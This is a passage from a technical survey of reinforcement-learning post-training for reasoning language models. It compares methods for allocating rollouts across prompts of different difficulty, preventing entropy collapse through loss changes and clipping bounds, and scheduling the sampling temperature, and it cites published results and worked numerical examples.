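| 4 / 12 | 0.875 | 0.460 | 1.335 |
| 2 / 14 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 1.012 |

Moving two rollouts from the easier prompt to the hard one helps. Moving four removes nearly all of that gain, and with more than four, the easier prompt loses more than the hard one gains. The best split is only 3% better than the equal one, which is about the improvement two extra rollouts would give.

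The best split also depends on how useful an informative group is for training. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the chance of an informative group by p(1 − p)², which approximates how much one update raises the success rate p. This factor peaks at p = 1/3 and is almost three times as large at 0.5 as at 0.05, so the best split in the example becomes 7/9.

An allocator that minimises gradient noise can instead give fewer rollouts to hard prompts, so two methods that both allocate by difficulty can shift rollouts in opposite directions. Averaging n rollouts reduces the variance of a prompt's noise from v to v/n, and for a fixed number of rollouts, the total across prompts is smallest when n is proportional to √v. If v is proportional to the reward variance p(1 − p), the prompt at 0.5 gets about 11 rollouts and the prompt at 0.05 gets about 5.

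### Filtering and resampling

*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which discards zero-advantage groups and draws more prompts until the batch is full. This requires no estimate of difficulty. In DAPO's main run, a full batch was 512 groups of 16 attempts. Adding dynamic sampling to DAPO's other changes raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, the largest increase from any single addition.

The number of extra rollouts needed depends on how many groups remain after filtering. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reports that, with a 1.5B model, DAPO generated 49,152 rollouts per step to train on 16,384. After the same number of training steps, DAPO averaged 46.8% over seven benchmarks, against 45.9% for GRPO, which had generated a third as many rollouts.

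DAPO found that the extra rollouts hardly changed total training time, because the run needed fewer steps and the extra rollouts can use capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the longest responses finish. Hardware that is already fully busy has no such idle capacity to use.

Filtering also shifts training toward prompts of medium difficulty. With groups of 8, a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 passes the filter 99% of the time, while one with a success rate of 0.05 passes only 34% of the time. Li and colleagues object that this removes the failures the model could learn most from. DAPO discards the group but keeps the prompt, so the model tries a hard prompt again when it next comes up, but with the same small group size.

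### Allocating by estimated difficulty

Li and colleagues use each prompt's success rate from the previous epoch to choose group sizes, solving a knapsack problem that maximises total value within a fixed number of rollouts. This shifts rollouts from solved prompts to hard ones, some of which receive as many as 93. The share of rollouts with a non-zero gradient rose by 20% to 40%, and benchmark scores rose by 2 to 4 points on average. They estimate that matching these results with equal group sizes would take about twice the compute.

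Estimates of a prompt's difficulty from the last epoch can be unreliable, because 8 wrong answers are weak evidence that the model can't solve the prompt, and the model has changed since then. HORA, the method in *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026), accounts for the change in the model by sampling 8 trial rollouts per prompt from the current model. It then distributes the rest of a budget that averages 32 rollouts per prompt. The trial rollouts stay in the group, but generation takes two rounds. HORA also divides each prompt's loss by its group size, so that prompts with more rollouts don't get more weight in the update.

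#### Rollout-GDRO

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) pool information across prompts in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Their method, Rollout-GDRO, records whether any of eight attempts at a prompt succeeded, averages this over recent visits, and sorts prompts into ten bins by that average. A prompt changes bins only if its average crosses the boundary by a margin, so that noise doesn't move it back and forth.

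For each bin, a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option pays best, chooses the number of rollouts per prompt. Every rollout carries a price that rises when the run overspends and falls when it underspends, which keeps the mean at 4. The theoretical target is the square-root rule. If bin b contains a share q_b of the prompts and has gradient variance v_b, its prompts should get

n_b = n̄ √v_b / Σ q_j √v_j

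rollouts each, where n̄ is the mean and the sum runs over all bins.

With rollouts divided unevenly among prompts, pass@8 at each run's best checkpoint rose from 50.7% to 56.1% on the Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 62.3% on the 4-billion model and from 62.0% to 67.8% on the 8-billion model. In separate runs, Panaganti and colleagues kept four rollouts for every prompt and reweighted the updates by difficulty. This gained 4.9 to 7.4 points, so uneven rollouts were not necessary for an improvement of this size.

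Rollout-GDRO gave the most rollouts, up to about 12 per prompt, to the high bins, which contain prompts that the model usually solves within eight attempts. Prompts that the model almost never solved received few. The paper describes the budget as moving toward hard prompts, but its definition of the bins suggests otherwise. This allocation fits the goal of reducing noise, but it makes Rollout-GDRO a poor choice for finding rare solutions.

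For the 4B model, the stage that computes advantages took 0.446 seconds per step instead of 0.043, which matters little if a step takes minutes. The difficulty statistic uses eight attempts while training uses four on average, so the method's total rollout count should include those used to compute the statistic.

Zong, Wang and Jiang (2026) deliberately favour prompts of medium difficulty in *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training*. Their method keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate p and scores the prompt by the expected value of p(1 − p). Prompts that score above the current threshold for using compute get the maximum number of rollouts, and the others get none. Average scores were 1.5 to 6.0 points higher than with GRPO on four models, and each allocation took less than a second. However, early failures can keep a prompt's score low for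 a long time. Sixteen failures in a row cut the score from 0.167 to 0.050, and it can recover only if the prompt is sampled again.

#### Bayes-adaptive allocation

Apart from HORA's trial round, all these methods fix the group sizes before the new rewards are available. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) instead allocates rollouts one at a time. It starts by treating every success rate as equally likely for each prompt. After s successes and f failures, the estimated rate is (1 + s) / (2 + s + f), so if a prompt's first four rollouts fail, its estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.17.

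Before training, a program works backwards from the last rollout. For every possible combination of successes and failures in the batch, it stores which prompt to sample next. The value of sampling prompt j is

p̂_j × V(one more success) + (1 − p̂_j) × V(one more failure)

where p̂_j is the estimated rate and V is the expected final value of the batch. During training the allocator only has to look up the answer.

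Allocating rollouts as results come in can beat any fixed split. In the two-prompt example, one could sample the prompt with a 0.5 success rate until it has both a right and a wrong answer, which takes three rollouts on average, and use the rest on the other prompt. This gives about 1.49 informative groups, compared with 1.37 for the best fixed split, although the easier prompt usually gets a very small group. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fixed 4/12 split between a medium and a hard question, which in the two-prompt example is hardly better than 8/8.

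With an average of 8 rollouts per prompt, the method beat equal allocation in all 42 comparisons (14 pairings of model and dataset, each under three training objectives). Its average gain over plain GRPO was 4.2 points, and gains were larger on datasets with more varied difficulty. The researchers chose among six definitions of batch value by comparing test accuracy, which weakens these results because it favours the chosen definition. They also describe their DAPO baseline as a change of loss, so the experiments don't show whether the method beats DAPO's resampling.

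The paper's chosen definition maximises the smallest reward variance in the batch. In the plotted training steps, it gave many extra rollouts to prompts with only correct answers, because those prompts have zero variance, just as unsolved prompts do. Part of the budget therefore went into looking for failures on easy prompts. Another definition counts the prompts with at least one success, which directs rollouts to unsolved prompts. It gave the highest accuracy in 3 of the 14 pairings, compared with 5 for the chosen definition.

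The lookup table limits the method to very small batches. With 4 prompts and 16 rollouts per GPU, as in the paper's 8B runs, there are about 735,000 combinations of counts. With 8 prompts and 32 rollouts, there would be more than 2 trillion. As formulated, the allocator also must wait for each reward before choosing the next prompt, which loses much of the speed gained by generating rollouts in parallel. The paper's claim that the method adds no online overhead covers only the optimisation, not the time spent waiting for rewards.

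#### Comparing allocators fairly

Most of these gains are relative to GRPO with a single batch shape and learning rate. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) finds that changing the balance between prompts and rollouts, or tuning the learning rate for each configuration, can change which selection method looks better. An allocator should therefore have to beat equal rollout groups of a well-chosen size.

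*C-GRPO* compares an adaptive rule for group size with fixed groups of about the same average size. The rule cut the average group from 32 rollouts to about 10, and the trained model scored 57.2% on GSM8K, against 53.1% with fixed groups of 10. Because this difference is about the size of the error in a single run, the paper concludes only that the rule does at least as well as fixed groups. The paper also counts the 38,400 extra completions that the rule needed for calibration. These took 6.6% of the running time when generated in large batches, but 36% to 47% in the released code, which used smaller batches.

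### When more samples are enough

Li and colleagues derive the average number of rollouts needed for an informative group, 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1. Together with the number needed for a 90% chance, it shows how quickly the price rises:

| Success rate | Average rollouts needed | Rollouts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 230 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 2,300 |

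Doubling a low success rate helps about as much as doubling the number of rollouts, so a more complex sampler is worth using only if it multiplies the success rate by more than it multiplies the compute per rollout. Ordinary samples also have the advantage of staying on-policy.

When a prompt's success rate is between about 0.05 and 0.1, it usually makes sense to try larger groups first, especially if rollouts can be moved from many other prompts that are already solved. Around 0.01, a few prompts can have 100 rollouts each, but a whole batch can't, so a sampler that triples the success rate would save many rollouts. At 0.001, even a group of 93 contains a correct answer only 9% of the time, and doubling the success rate raises that to 17%. Such a prompt is too hard for larger groups, and for any sampler that doesn't raise the success rate roughly tenfold.

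If a prompt's success rate is exactly zero, no division of the budget produces a reward signal from it. The options are to train on easier versions first, to supply worked solutions, or to leave the prompt out for now, since training on other prompts can raise its success rate. Cheng and colleagues found that training only on problems with no success in 128 attempts made the model much worse at easier ones. Replacing half of those problems with easy ones largely prevented this, though accuracy on the hard problems was slightly lower.

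## Preserving randomness through the training loss

Dividing the budget well helps little once the policy has narrowed so far that the rollouts for a prompt all look alike. Changing the loss, the formula that converts advantages into weight changes, can slow that narrowing. It alters only what the model learns from the current rollouts, so any gain in variety appears in later batches. Most of these methods reweight the reward signal, so the model learns nothing from a prompt whose rollouts have all failed, because every advantage there is zero.

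### Why entropy falls

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with no term in the loss to preserve entropy. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The first 800 accounted for more than 93% of each, so accuracy improved little in the last two thirds of training.

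Their explanation starts from the softmax. If an update changes the logit of token v by Δh(v), the entropy at that position changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov( ln P(v), Δh(v) )

where the covariance runs over tokens drawn from the current policy. Training raises logits in line with advantages, so entropy falls when the tokens the model already prefers are also the ones that score well.

Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.325. Adding 0.1 to the more likely token's logit lowers the entropy to 0.306, while adding 0.1 to the less likely token's logit raises it to 0.345. The more likely token gets nine times as many updates, but each one moves the probabilities only a ninth as far. These effects would cancel if both tokens had the same average advantage. In practice they don't, because a pretrained model tends to be more confident where it is right. Cui and colleagues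 found that the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage was high early in training and then declined, but stayed positive and kept lowering entropy.

They also fitted a curve to validation accuracy R and entropy H over the course of each run:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. R rises by 1.07a as entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.5, but by only 0.65a as entropy falls from 0.5 to zero. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches its predicted ceiling of b − a. Cui and colleagues estimated the constants from the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. For a given model size, the constants were the same for every reinforcement learning algorithm they used.

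The fit is useful for forecasting an unmodified run, but it doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve would connect them even if accuracy stalled for another reason, such as running out of unsolved prompts.

### Corrections to the covariance account

The covariance explains the overall trend better than it predicts individual steps. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared Cui and colleagues' estimate with the entropy change measured during GRPO training of three models, and found rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08. They attribute the low correlations to the estimate's assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own estimate, computed separately for each position, reached 0.61 to 0.72.

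In that estimate, the effect of a token depends on its advantage A, its probability P, the entropy H at its position, and whether clipping has removed its gradient. Leaving aside clipping and the correction for older weights, the effect is proportional to A × δ, with

δ = −P(1 − P)(ln P + H)

The sign of δ changes at P = exp(−H). Where four tokens are equally likely the threshold is 0.25, and at an entropy of 0.17 it is 0.84. Tokens above the threshold count as likely and those below it as unlikely, which gives four cases:

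| | In a correct rollout | In a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

When Hao and colleagues trained only on correct rollouts, entropy collapsed quickly. When they trained only on wrong ones, it stayed high.

The covariance account also doesn't fully explain how clipping affects entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports an interaction between the two that contradicts Cui and colleagues' one-step estimate. But clipping can't be the only cause of entropy collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a single update per batch, so clipping never applied. Entropy still fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps, much as it did with eight updates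 per batch.

### Entropy bonuses

The classical remedy adds the entropy of every position to the objective:

J′ = J + β Σ H(t)

where J is the original objective, H(t) is the entropy at position t, and β sets the strength. The bonus rewards uncertainty everywhere, including in the middle of a word or a routine calculation. *PAEC* (2026) criticises this as inefficient for long responses and instead applies a minimum entropy at positions where the choice of token is likely to affect the later reasoning.

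It is also hard to choose a fixed β that works for a whole run. With β = 0.01, Xu and colleagues saw entropy and response length surge after about 400 steps. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 47.8%, compared with 45.5% for GRPO, but the extra randomness evidently did not widen the range of problems the model could solve. Pass@32 was lower than with GRPO on all four benchmarks where they measured it, including the 2024 AIME (50.1% against 59.8%).

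Some training methods therefore vary the bonus. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tests an adaptive version that adjusts β to keep entropy above a threshold, for example the entropy before training. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, leaves the bonus out until entropy has fallen for a sustained period and reward has stopped improving. Training then resumes from the last checkpoint before the collapse, with the bonus added. Requiring both signs avoids mistaking ordinary learning for a collapse.

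Prompt difficulty also matters. In the *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues tested an entropy bonus together with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages the policy's output distribution from moving away from the starting model's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 256 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, using the easy and hard problem sets from their study of group sizes. On the easy set, using both terms gave the highest reward and prevented early collapse. On the hard set, the two terms destabilised training, and removing both gave higher reward.

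Zero-advantage groups explain part of the instability. When a prompt has a success rate of 0.02, all 16 answers in a group are wrong about 72% of the time. The reward signal is then zero, but the entropy bonus still pushes the model toward randomness. Excluding these groups from the two extra terms reduced the instability but did not end it. Entropy still exploded when rare correct answers appeared, perhaps because a lone success gets such a large advantage. Cheng, Xie and colleagues recommend leaving out both terms for mixed problem sets. The ablation covers only one model and one batch shape, and a run with a much smaller β might behave differently.

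### Entropy-shaped advantages

Another approach uses entropy to decide how strongly to update each token. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, replace the advantage A with

A′ = A + min( αH, |A|/κ )

where H is the entropy at the token's position. They use α = 0.4 and κ = 2 with GRPO. For H = 1, a correct rollout's advantage of +1.73 becomes +2.13, and a wrong rollout's −0.58 becomes −0.29. Because κ is greater than 1, the extra term can never reverse the sign of an advantage.

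The trainer treats the entropy H as a constant here, so no gradient pushes it upward. The formula rewards the model for what it did at uncertain positions, which often hold words such as "because" or "however" that connect steps of an argument. Cheng, Huang and colleagues intend this to produce longer and deeper reasoning, and they expect the model to become more certain at those positions.

Strengthening the updates for tokens at high-entropy positions is an unreliable way to preserve randomness. Hao and colleagues found that these tokens cause the largest entropy changes, so strengthening their updates speeds up any rise or fall in entropy already under way. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, once entropy had begun to fall, it fell faster with this method than with plain GRPO. The same happened with GTPO, which also favours high-entropy tokens.

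### Raising the upper clipping bound

GRPO usually clips ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, at 1.2. A token with probability 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, so clipping never limits its increase. Clipping thus restricts rare tokens in correct rollouts, the tokens whose reinforcement would raise entropy.

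*DAPO* separates the two bounds:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A )

with ε_low = 0.2 and ε_high = 0.28. This change is known as Clip-Higher. The rare token can now reach 0.0128 within one batch. That looks trivial, but the bound applies afresh to each new batch, so the difference compounds. If the token reached the bound every time, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches at the old setting and 16 at the new one. DAPO's measurements support the explanation, since the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2.

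The lower clipping bound helps preserve entropy because it limits how far an update can suppress a token from a wrong rollout. DAPO leaves it at 0.2, since loosening it would let the update push the probabilities of rare tokens toward zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested removing each bound and found that entropy rose without the upper bound and fell without the lower one.

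A higher upper bound has no effect in strictly on-policy training. With one update per batch, the new and old weights are identical when the trainer computes the gradient, so ρ equals 1 for every token and neither bound applies. Before tuning ε_high, it is worth checking how many updates each batch receives and what share of tokens the trainer clips. DAPO makes 16 updates per batch, so clipping can affect every update after the first.

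A uniformly higher bound also gives more room to tokens that are already fairly likely. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the bounds wider for unlikely tokens and narrower for likely ones. Widening the upper bound this way raised entropy steadily, and widening the lower one reduced it, so the method can schedule increases and decreases in entropy during a run. The method still depends on making several updates per batch.

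### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues' own remedies intervene on a tiny share of tokens. For every token i in a batch of N tokens, the trainer computes

c(i) = (ln P(i) − mean ln P) × (A(i) − mean A)

which is that token's contribution to the covariance. Clip-Cov then picks tokens at random from those with c(i) inside a chosen range and sets their gradients to zero. The original settings, as given in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), are a range of 1 to 5 and a share of 0.0002, or 200 tokens in a million.

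KL-Cov ranks the tokens by c(i) and penalises changes to the top ones. For those tokens the objective becomes

ρA − β KL(old policy ‖ new policy)

and for the rest it stays ρA. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) uses a share of 0.02%, which is again 200 in a million, with β = 1. In strictly on-policy training KL-Cov has the same problem as the higher clipping bound, because the gradient of the penalty is zero when the old and new policies are identical. Clip-Cov still works there.

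At the entropies common in mathematics runs, Clip-Cov appears to preserve entropy mainly by sparing rare tokens in failed rollouts, although summaries of these methods usually say that they hold back the reinforcement of confident, correct tokens. At an average entropy of 0.3, the mean of ln P is about −0.3, so even a token with probability 1 is only 0.3 above the mean. The largest advantage in a group of 8 is 2.65, so c(i) for such a token is at most about 0.8, which is below the range that Clip-Cov uses. In contrast, a token with probability 0.01 in a wrong rollout with advantage −0.58 has a c(i) of (−4.6 + 0.3) × (−0.58) = 2.5. It is therefore worth checking which tokens Clip-Cov selects.

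Clip-Cov and KL-Cov can both keep entropy up. *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running them in the open-source training library verl, reports that once the baseline's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than 10 times higher. On a 7B model, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 38.6% with GRPO to 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. On a 32B model, it rose from 45.8% to 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. Clip-Higher gained less, reaching 38.8% on the 7B model and 47.2% on the 32B model.

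The settings don't transfer automatically. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an agent, describes a Clip-Cov run in which entropy settled into a slow decline from about 0.73 to 0.64. The run used the original settings, and the account warns against confusing them with a later default, which has a share of 0.001 and a different range.

### Balancing entropy and steering it to a target

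Most of the methods so far push entropy in one direction without controlling where it ends up. On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), the method of Xu and colleagues, tries to hold it steady. It estimates each token's effect on entropy and adds up the increases, U, and the sizes of the decreases, D. It then computes

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

and multiplies the updates of entropy-increasing tokens by 1 + λ and those of entropy-decreasing tokens by 1 − λ. If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. OPEFO needs no clipping, so it works with one update per batch.

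OPEFO raised average accuracy over strictly on-policy GRPO from 50.1% to 52.4% on a 7B model and from 50.1% to 51.9% on a 4B model, and entropy stayed stable. But λ averaged only 0.001 during training, so the weights typically changed by a tenth of a percent, which is hard to reconcile with the severe imbalance the method is meant to correct. Fixing λ at 0.001 gave 49.8%, no better than leaving it out, so any benefit must come from changes in λ between batches. Xu and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its benchmark average, which makes small differences less convincing.

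Entrocraft lets the user set a target range and change it over time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, do this by rejecting some of the rollouts before the update:

1. The trainer measures the average entropy of the batch.
2. If entropy is within the target range, the trainer uses every rollout.
3. If it is below the range, the trainer drops the rollouts with positive advantages and learns only from the below-average ones.
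4. If it is above the range, the trainer drops those with negative advantages.

The filter relies on the tendency of correct rollouts to lower entropy and wrong ones to raise it. Unlike earlier analyses, Li, Wang and colleagues derive this without treating each logit as a separate parameter, but the result holds only when the model gives the rollout a high enough probability. In their runs, this condition held on average.

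Training with a constant entropy target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 samples. By then most rollouts were correct, so raising entropy relied on a few wrong ones. Lowering the target range linearly from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 avoided the problem. With this schedule, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 13.1% after 100,000 samples to 16.2% after 400,000. Over the same period, accuracy fell from 9.9% to 9.4% with GRPO and rose from 9.6% to 13.6% with Clip-Higher.

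These target values suit that model and would need adjusting for others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at an entropy of about 0.25, so a target of 0.6 would make the filter discard correct rollouts from the first step. This is a serious drawback on hard prompts. If one rollout in a group of 8 succeeds while entropy is below the range, Entrocraft discards the only correct solution and trains on the seven failures. The compute used to generate that solution is wasted, and many batches may pass before the model samples another.

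### Signs of too much entropy

Too much entropy can ruin a training run, just as too little can. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) examined runs in which reward fell by more than half within 50 updates and stayed down. Entropy rose sharply as each collapse began. Suppressing the tokens with the largest predicted increase in entropy, according to the first-order estimate, made training more stable, while suppressing those with the largest predicted decrease made the collapse happen sooner. An entropy-preserving method can therefore do harm in a run where entropy is already rising.

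Response length is the most useful metric to track alongside entropy. If both rise while reward stalls, the model is probably rambling, and reading a few rollouts will usually confirm it. The cause may be another part of the loss, such as how it averages over tokens. GRPO's original averaging gives each token in a long rollout less weight, and *DAPO* found that this barely penalized gibberish and repetition, so entropy and length both grew. Averaging over all tokens in the batch instead made the growth healthier.

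Clip-Cov has failed this way in two studies. In the study by Li, Wang and colleagues, entropy exploded after 300,000 samples and accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 79.7% to 77.5%. Yu, Li and Wu's 7B run failed much more severely, ending with responses at the token limit and almost no correct answers. Around the time of the failure, most of that run's updates contained no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

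Extra entropy can also go almost entirely to wrong answers. Suppose 30% of rollouts are correct, with an entropy of 0.3, and the rest have an entropy of 0.6. If a bonus raises the entropy of the wrong rollouts to 0.9, the average rises from 0.51 to 0.72, although the correct solutions are no more varied. Plotting entropy separately for correct and wrong rollouts reveals this. If only the curve for wrong rollouts rises and the success rate doesn't improve, it makes sense to try a weaker bonus or a lower entropy target next.

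## Setting and scheduling the sampling temperature

Changing the sampling temperature affects the next batch of rollouts, whereas changes to the loss take many updates to affect them. Changing the temperature requires no extra computation, but it increases the off-policy mismatch.

### What a higher temperature changes

Raising the temperature T never changes the ranking of the tokens. If three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 at T = 1, they have about 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02 at T = 1.2. The rarest token becomes about twice as likely, while the probability of the most likely token falls only slightly.

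For the collapsed model that chose algebra over geometry 98% of the time, sampling at T = 1.2 raises the probability of the geometric approach from 0.02 to 0.038, and the chance that a group of 8 rollouts contains both approaches from 15% to 26%. But temperature has little effect on an approach that the model gives almost no probability. It also barely changes the distribution at positions where one token has nearly all the probability, which often include the first token of a response.

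The same temperature also applies to every later token. In a routine 200-token calculation where the right token always has probability 0.999, the model makes no errors 82% of the time at T = 1. At T = 1.2, this falls to 53% if a single wrong token holds the remaining 0.001, and to 14% if 1,000 wrong tokens share it equally, because a higher temperature raises the probabilities of the rarest tokens by the largest factor. Raising the temperature can therefore lose more correct solutions than it finds, and the risk grows with the length of the response.

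A short pilot run is a poor way to choose T. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that high-temperature sampling lowered test accuracy early in training but led to larger improvements in the end. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* that a temperature that performs best early can later make a run collapse. Training converged satisfactorily only below about 1.4 when they tried many fixed temperatures on a 1.5B model.

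### Correcting for the changed sampler

If the sampler runs at T = 1.2 and the trainer computes probabilities at T = 1, the update is off-policy. One remedy is for the trainer to use the sampling temperature too, in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio ρ. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with a sampler whose temperature varied from token to token. Using the sampler's temperatures in the update gave better results and steadier training than using a fixed base temperature, especially early on, when gradients were large. The drawback is that training then improves the model's performance at T, while users may sample at another temperature.

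The other remedy keeps the trainer at T = 1 and reweights the samples. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) multiplies the contribution of a sample y by

w = min( P_old(y) / P_sampler(y), C )

where P_old is the probability under the weights that generated y, at T = 1, and C is a cap. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied importance sampling to the numerical gap between inference engine and trainer, and *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that TIS stabilises training even when the engine uses heavily rounded numbers.

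The cap is there because the weights can vary widely. Yang, Yang and colleagues prove that the mean squared weight, which measures how much the correction inflates the noise in the gradient, is lowest at T = 1 and grows as T moves away from 1 in either direction. For the three tokens above, it is 1.0175 at T = 1.2 and 2.45 at T = 0.5. Cold sampling is worse because it makes rare tokens rarer. At T = 0.5, the sampler draws the 0.01 token about once in 8,000 tries, and its uncapped weight is 82.

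The weight for a whole response is the product of its token weights, so small differences compound. At T = 1.2, the mean squared weight is 5.7 over 100 positions like this one and about 34 million over 1,000. Weighting each token separately avoids this growth but introduces some bias.

*Training inference mismatch*, from the documentation of the fine-tuning library swift, recommends tracking the effective sample size, which is the squared mean of the weights divided by their mean square. A value of 1 means every sample counts equally. In the 100-position example it would be 0.18. The share of weights that hit the cap is also worth logging, because a high share means the correction is mostly switched off.

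### Changing the temperature over training

At a fixed temperature, samples become less varied as the policy sharpens. If training doubled every logit, sampling at T = 2 would restore the original distribution exactly. *POLARIS*, by An, Xie and colleagues, uses this idea and raises the temperature as entropy falls. In practice, training changes some logits far more than others, so a higher temperature can restore the earlier average entropy without restoring the options the model has lost.

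The 4B model described in *Seed's Open-Source RL Recipe Makes 4B Model Rival 235B on Math Reasoning* (2025) reached 81.2% on the 2024 AIME and 79.4% on the 2025 AIME. These scores are weak evidence of the temperature schedule's own effect, since the recipe changed several things at once. ByteDance Seed, one of the teams involved, credits the choice of data as well as the training settings.

Zhuang and colleagues compared different ways of raising the temperature during training. Raising T by 0.1 every 50 steps did about as well as a continuous linear rise, on both pass@1 and pass@32, but raising it by 0.05 every 25 steps lowered accuracy. They suggest that the model had not yet used up the variety from one increase before the next, but noise between runs is at least as likely an explanation. The two stepped schedules rise at the same average rate, and the finer one is closer to a straight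 line, so it is hard to see why it should do worse than both alternatives.

#### Learning the temperature from advantages

Temperature Adaptive Meta Policy Optimization (TAMPO) lets the rewards choose the temperature. Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, give the sampler ten candidate temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. Each training step goes like this:

1. The sampler draws one candidate T and generates all the rollouts of the step with it.
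2. GRPO computes advantages and updates the model, with the ratio ρ taken at T.
3. For each rollout, the trainer computes how likely the model would have been to write it at each of the ten temperatures. This needs no new rollouts.
4. The trainer converts the ten likelihoods into weights that sum to 1 and multiplies them by the rollout's advantage.
5. It averages the results over the batch, adds them to a running average with a weight of 5%, and turns that average into the probabilities for the next draw.

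A correct rollout with an advantage of +1.73 and weights of 0.7 at T = 1.2 and 0.3 at T = 1.1 adds 1.21 to the score of 1.2 and 0.52 to the score of 1.1. A wrong rollout lowers the scores of the temperatures that make it most likely. The paper's formulas are inconsistent about whether to average or sum the log-likelihood over tokens, so anyone implementing this has to choose. If a rollout's log-likelihood differs by 0.01 per token between two temperatures, the sum over 3,000 tokens differs by 30, and the temperature with the higher likelihood takes almost all the weight. With the average, the two weights are nearly equal.

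The method gets no training signal from groups in which every answer is wrong, so it can't detect when sampling at a higher temperature would have solved one of those prompts. It favours temperatures that make known successes more likely, which is different from finding new ones.

Dang and colleagues trained a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, for 200 steps with 32 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

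| Training temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.1 | 57.8 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 42.0 | 60.8 |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 41.6 | 61.1 |
| Fixed at 1.5 | 42.6 | 62.1 |
| Rising from 0.9 to 1.5 | 42.8 | 59.7 |
| TAMPO | 44.5 | 63.8 |

Training took about 9 hours 54 minutes with or without TAMPO. TAMPO's gain is less secure than it looks in the table, because 1.3 of the 1.7 points by which it beat the rising schedule on pass@1 come from solving seven of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME instead of five. Changing TAMPO's own settings also changed the score by more than the gain. Always choosing the best-scoring temperature gave 40.9, and a running-average weight of 1% gave 41.6, neither better than a fixed temperature.

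The learned temperature started near 1.3 and then drifted down, whereas the *POLARIS* schedule rises. Their different goals may explain this. Keeping variety constant requires a higher temperature as the policy sharpens, while repeating successes requires a lower one once the policy is good. The rising schedule in the table had the best pass@1 of the simple baselines but the worst pass@8, so that result doesn't show which direction is better.

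Dang and colleagues also looked at which temperature fits each rollout best. Most rollouts sampled at a fixed temperature of 1.5 best fitted a temperature well below 1.5, and most sampled at 0.9 best fitted one well above 0.9. They take this as evidence that the best temperature lies in between. However, if the sampler and the trainer assign the same probabilities, a long text sampled at T should fit T best, apart from chance. Part of the signal may therefore come from a mismatch between the sampler and the trainer.

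#### Reheating a collapsed policy

Once entropy has collapsed, a trainer can also build the higher temperature into the weights. In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) pause reinforcement learning and train the model to imitate itself at T = 1.2. The model generates responses at its normal temperature, and at every position the trainer minimises the KL divergence from the T = 1.2 distribution to the model's own. For the three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, this lowers the first logit and raises the other two. Reinforcement learning then resumes at T = 1, so there is no mismatch to correct.

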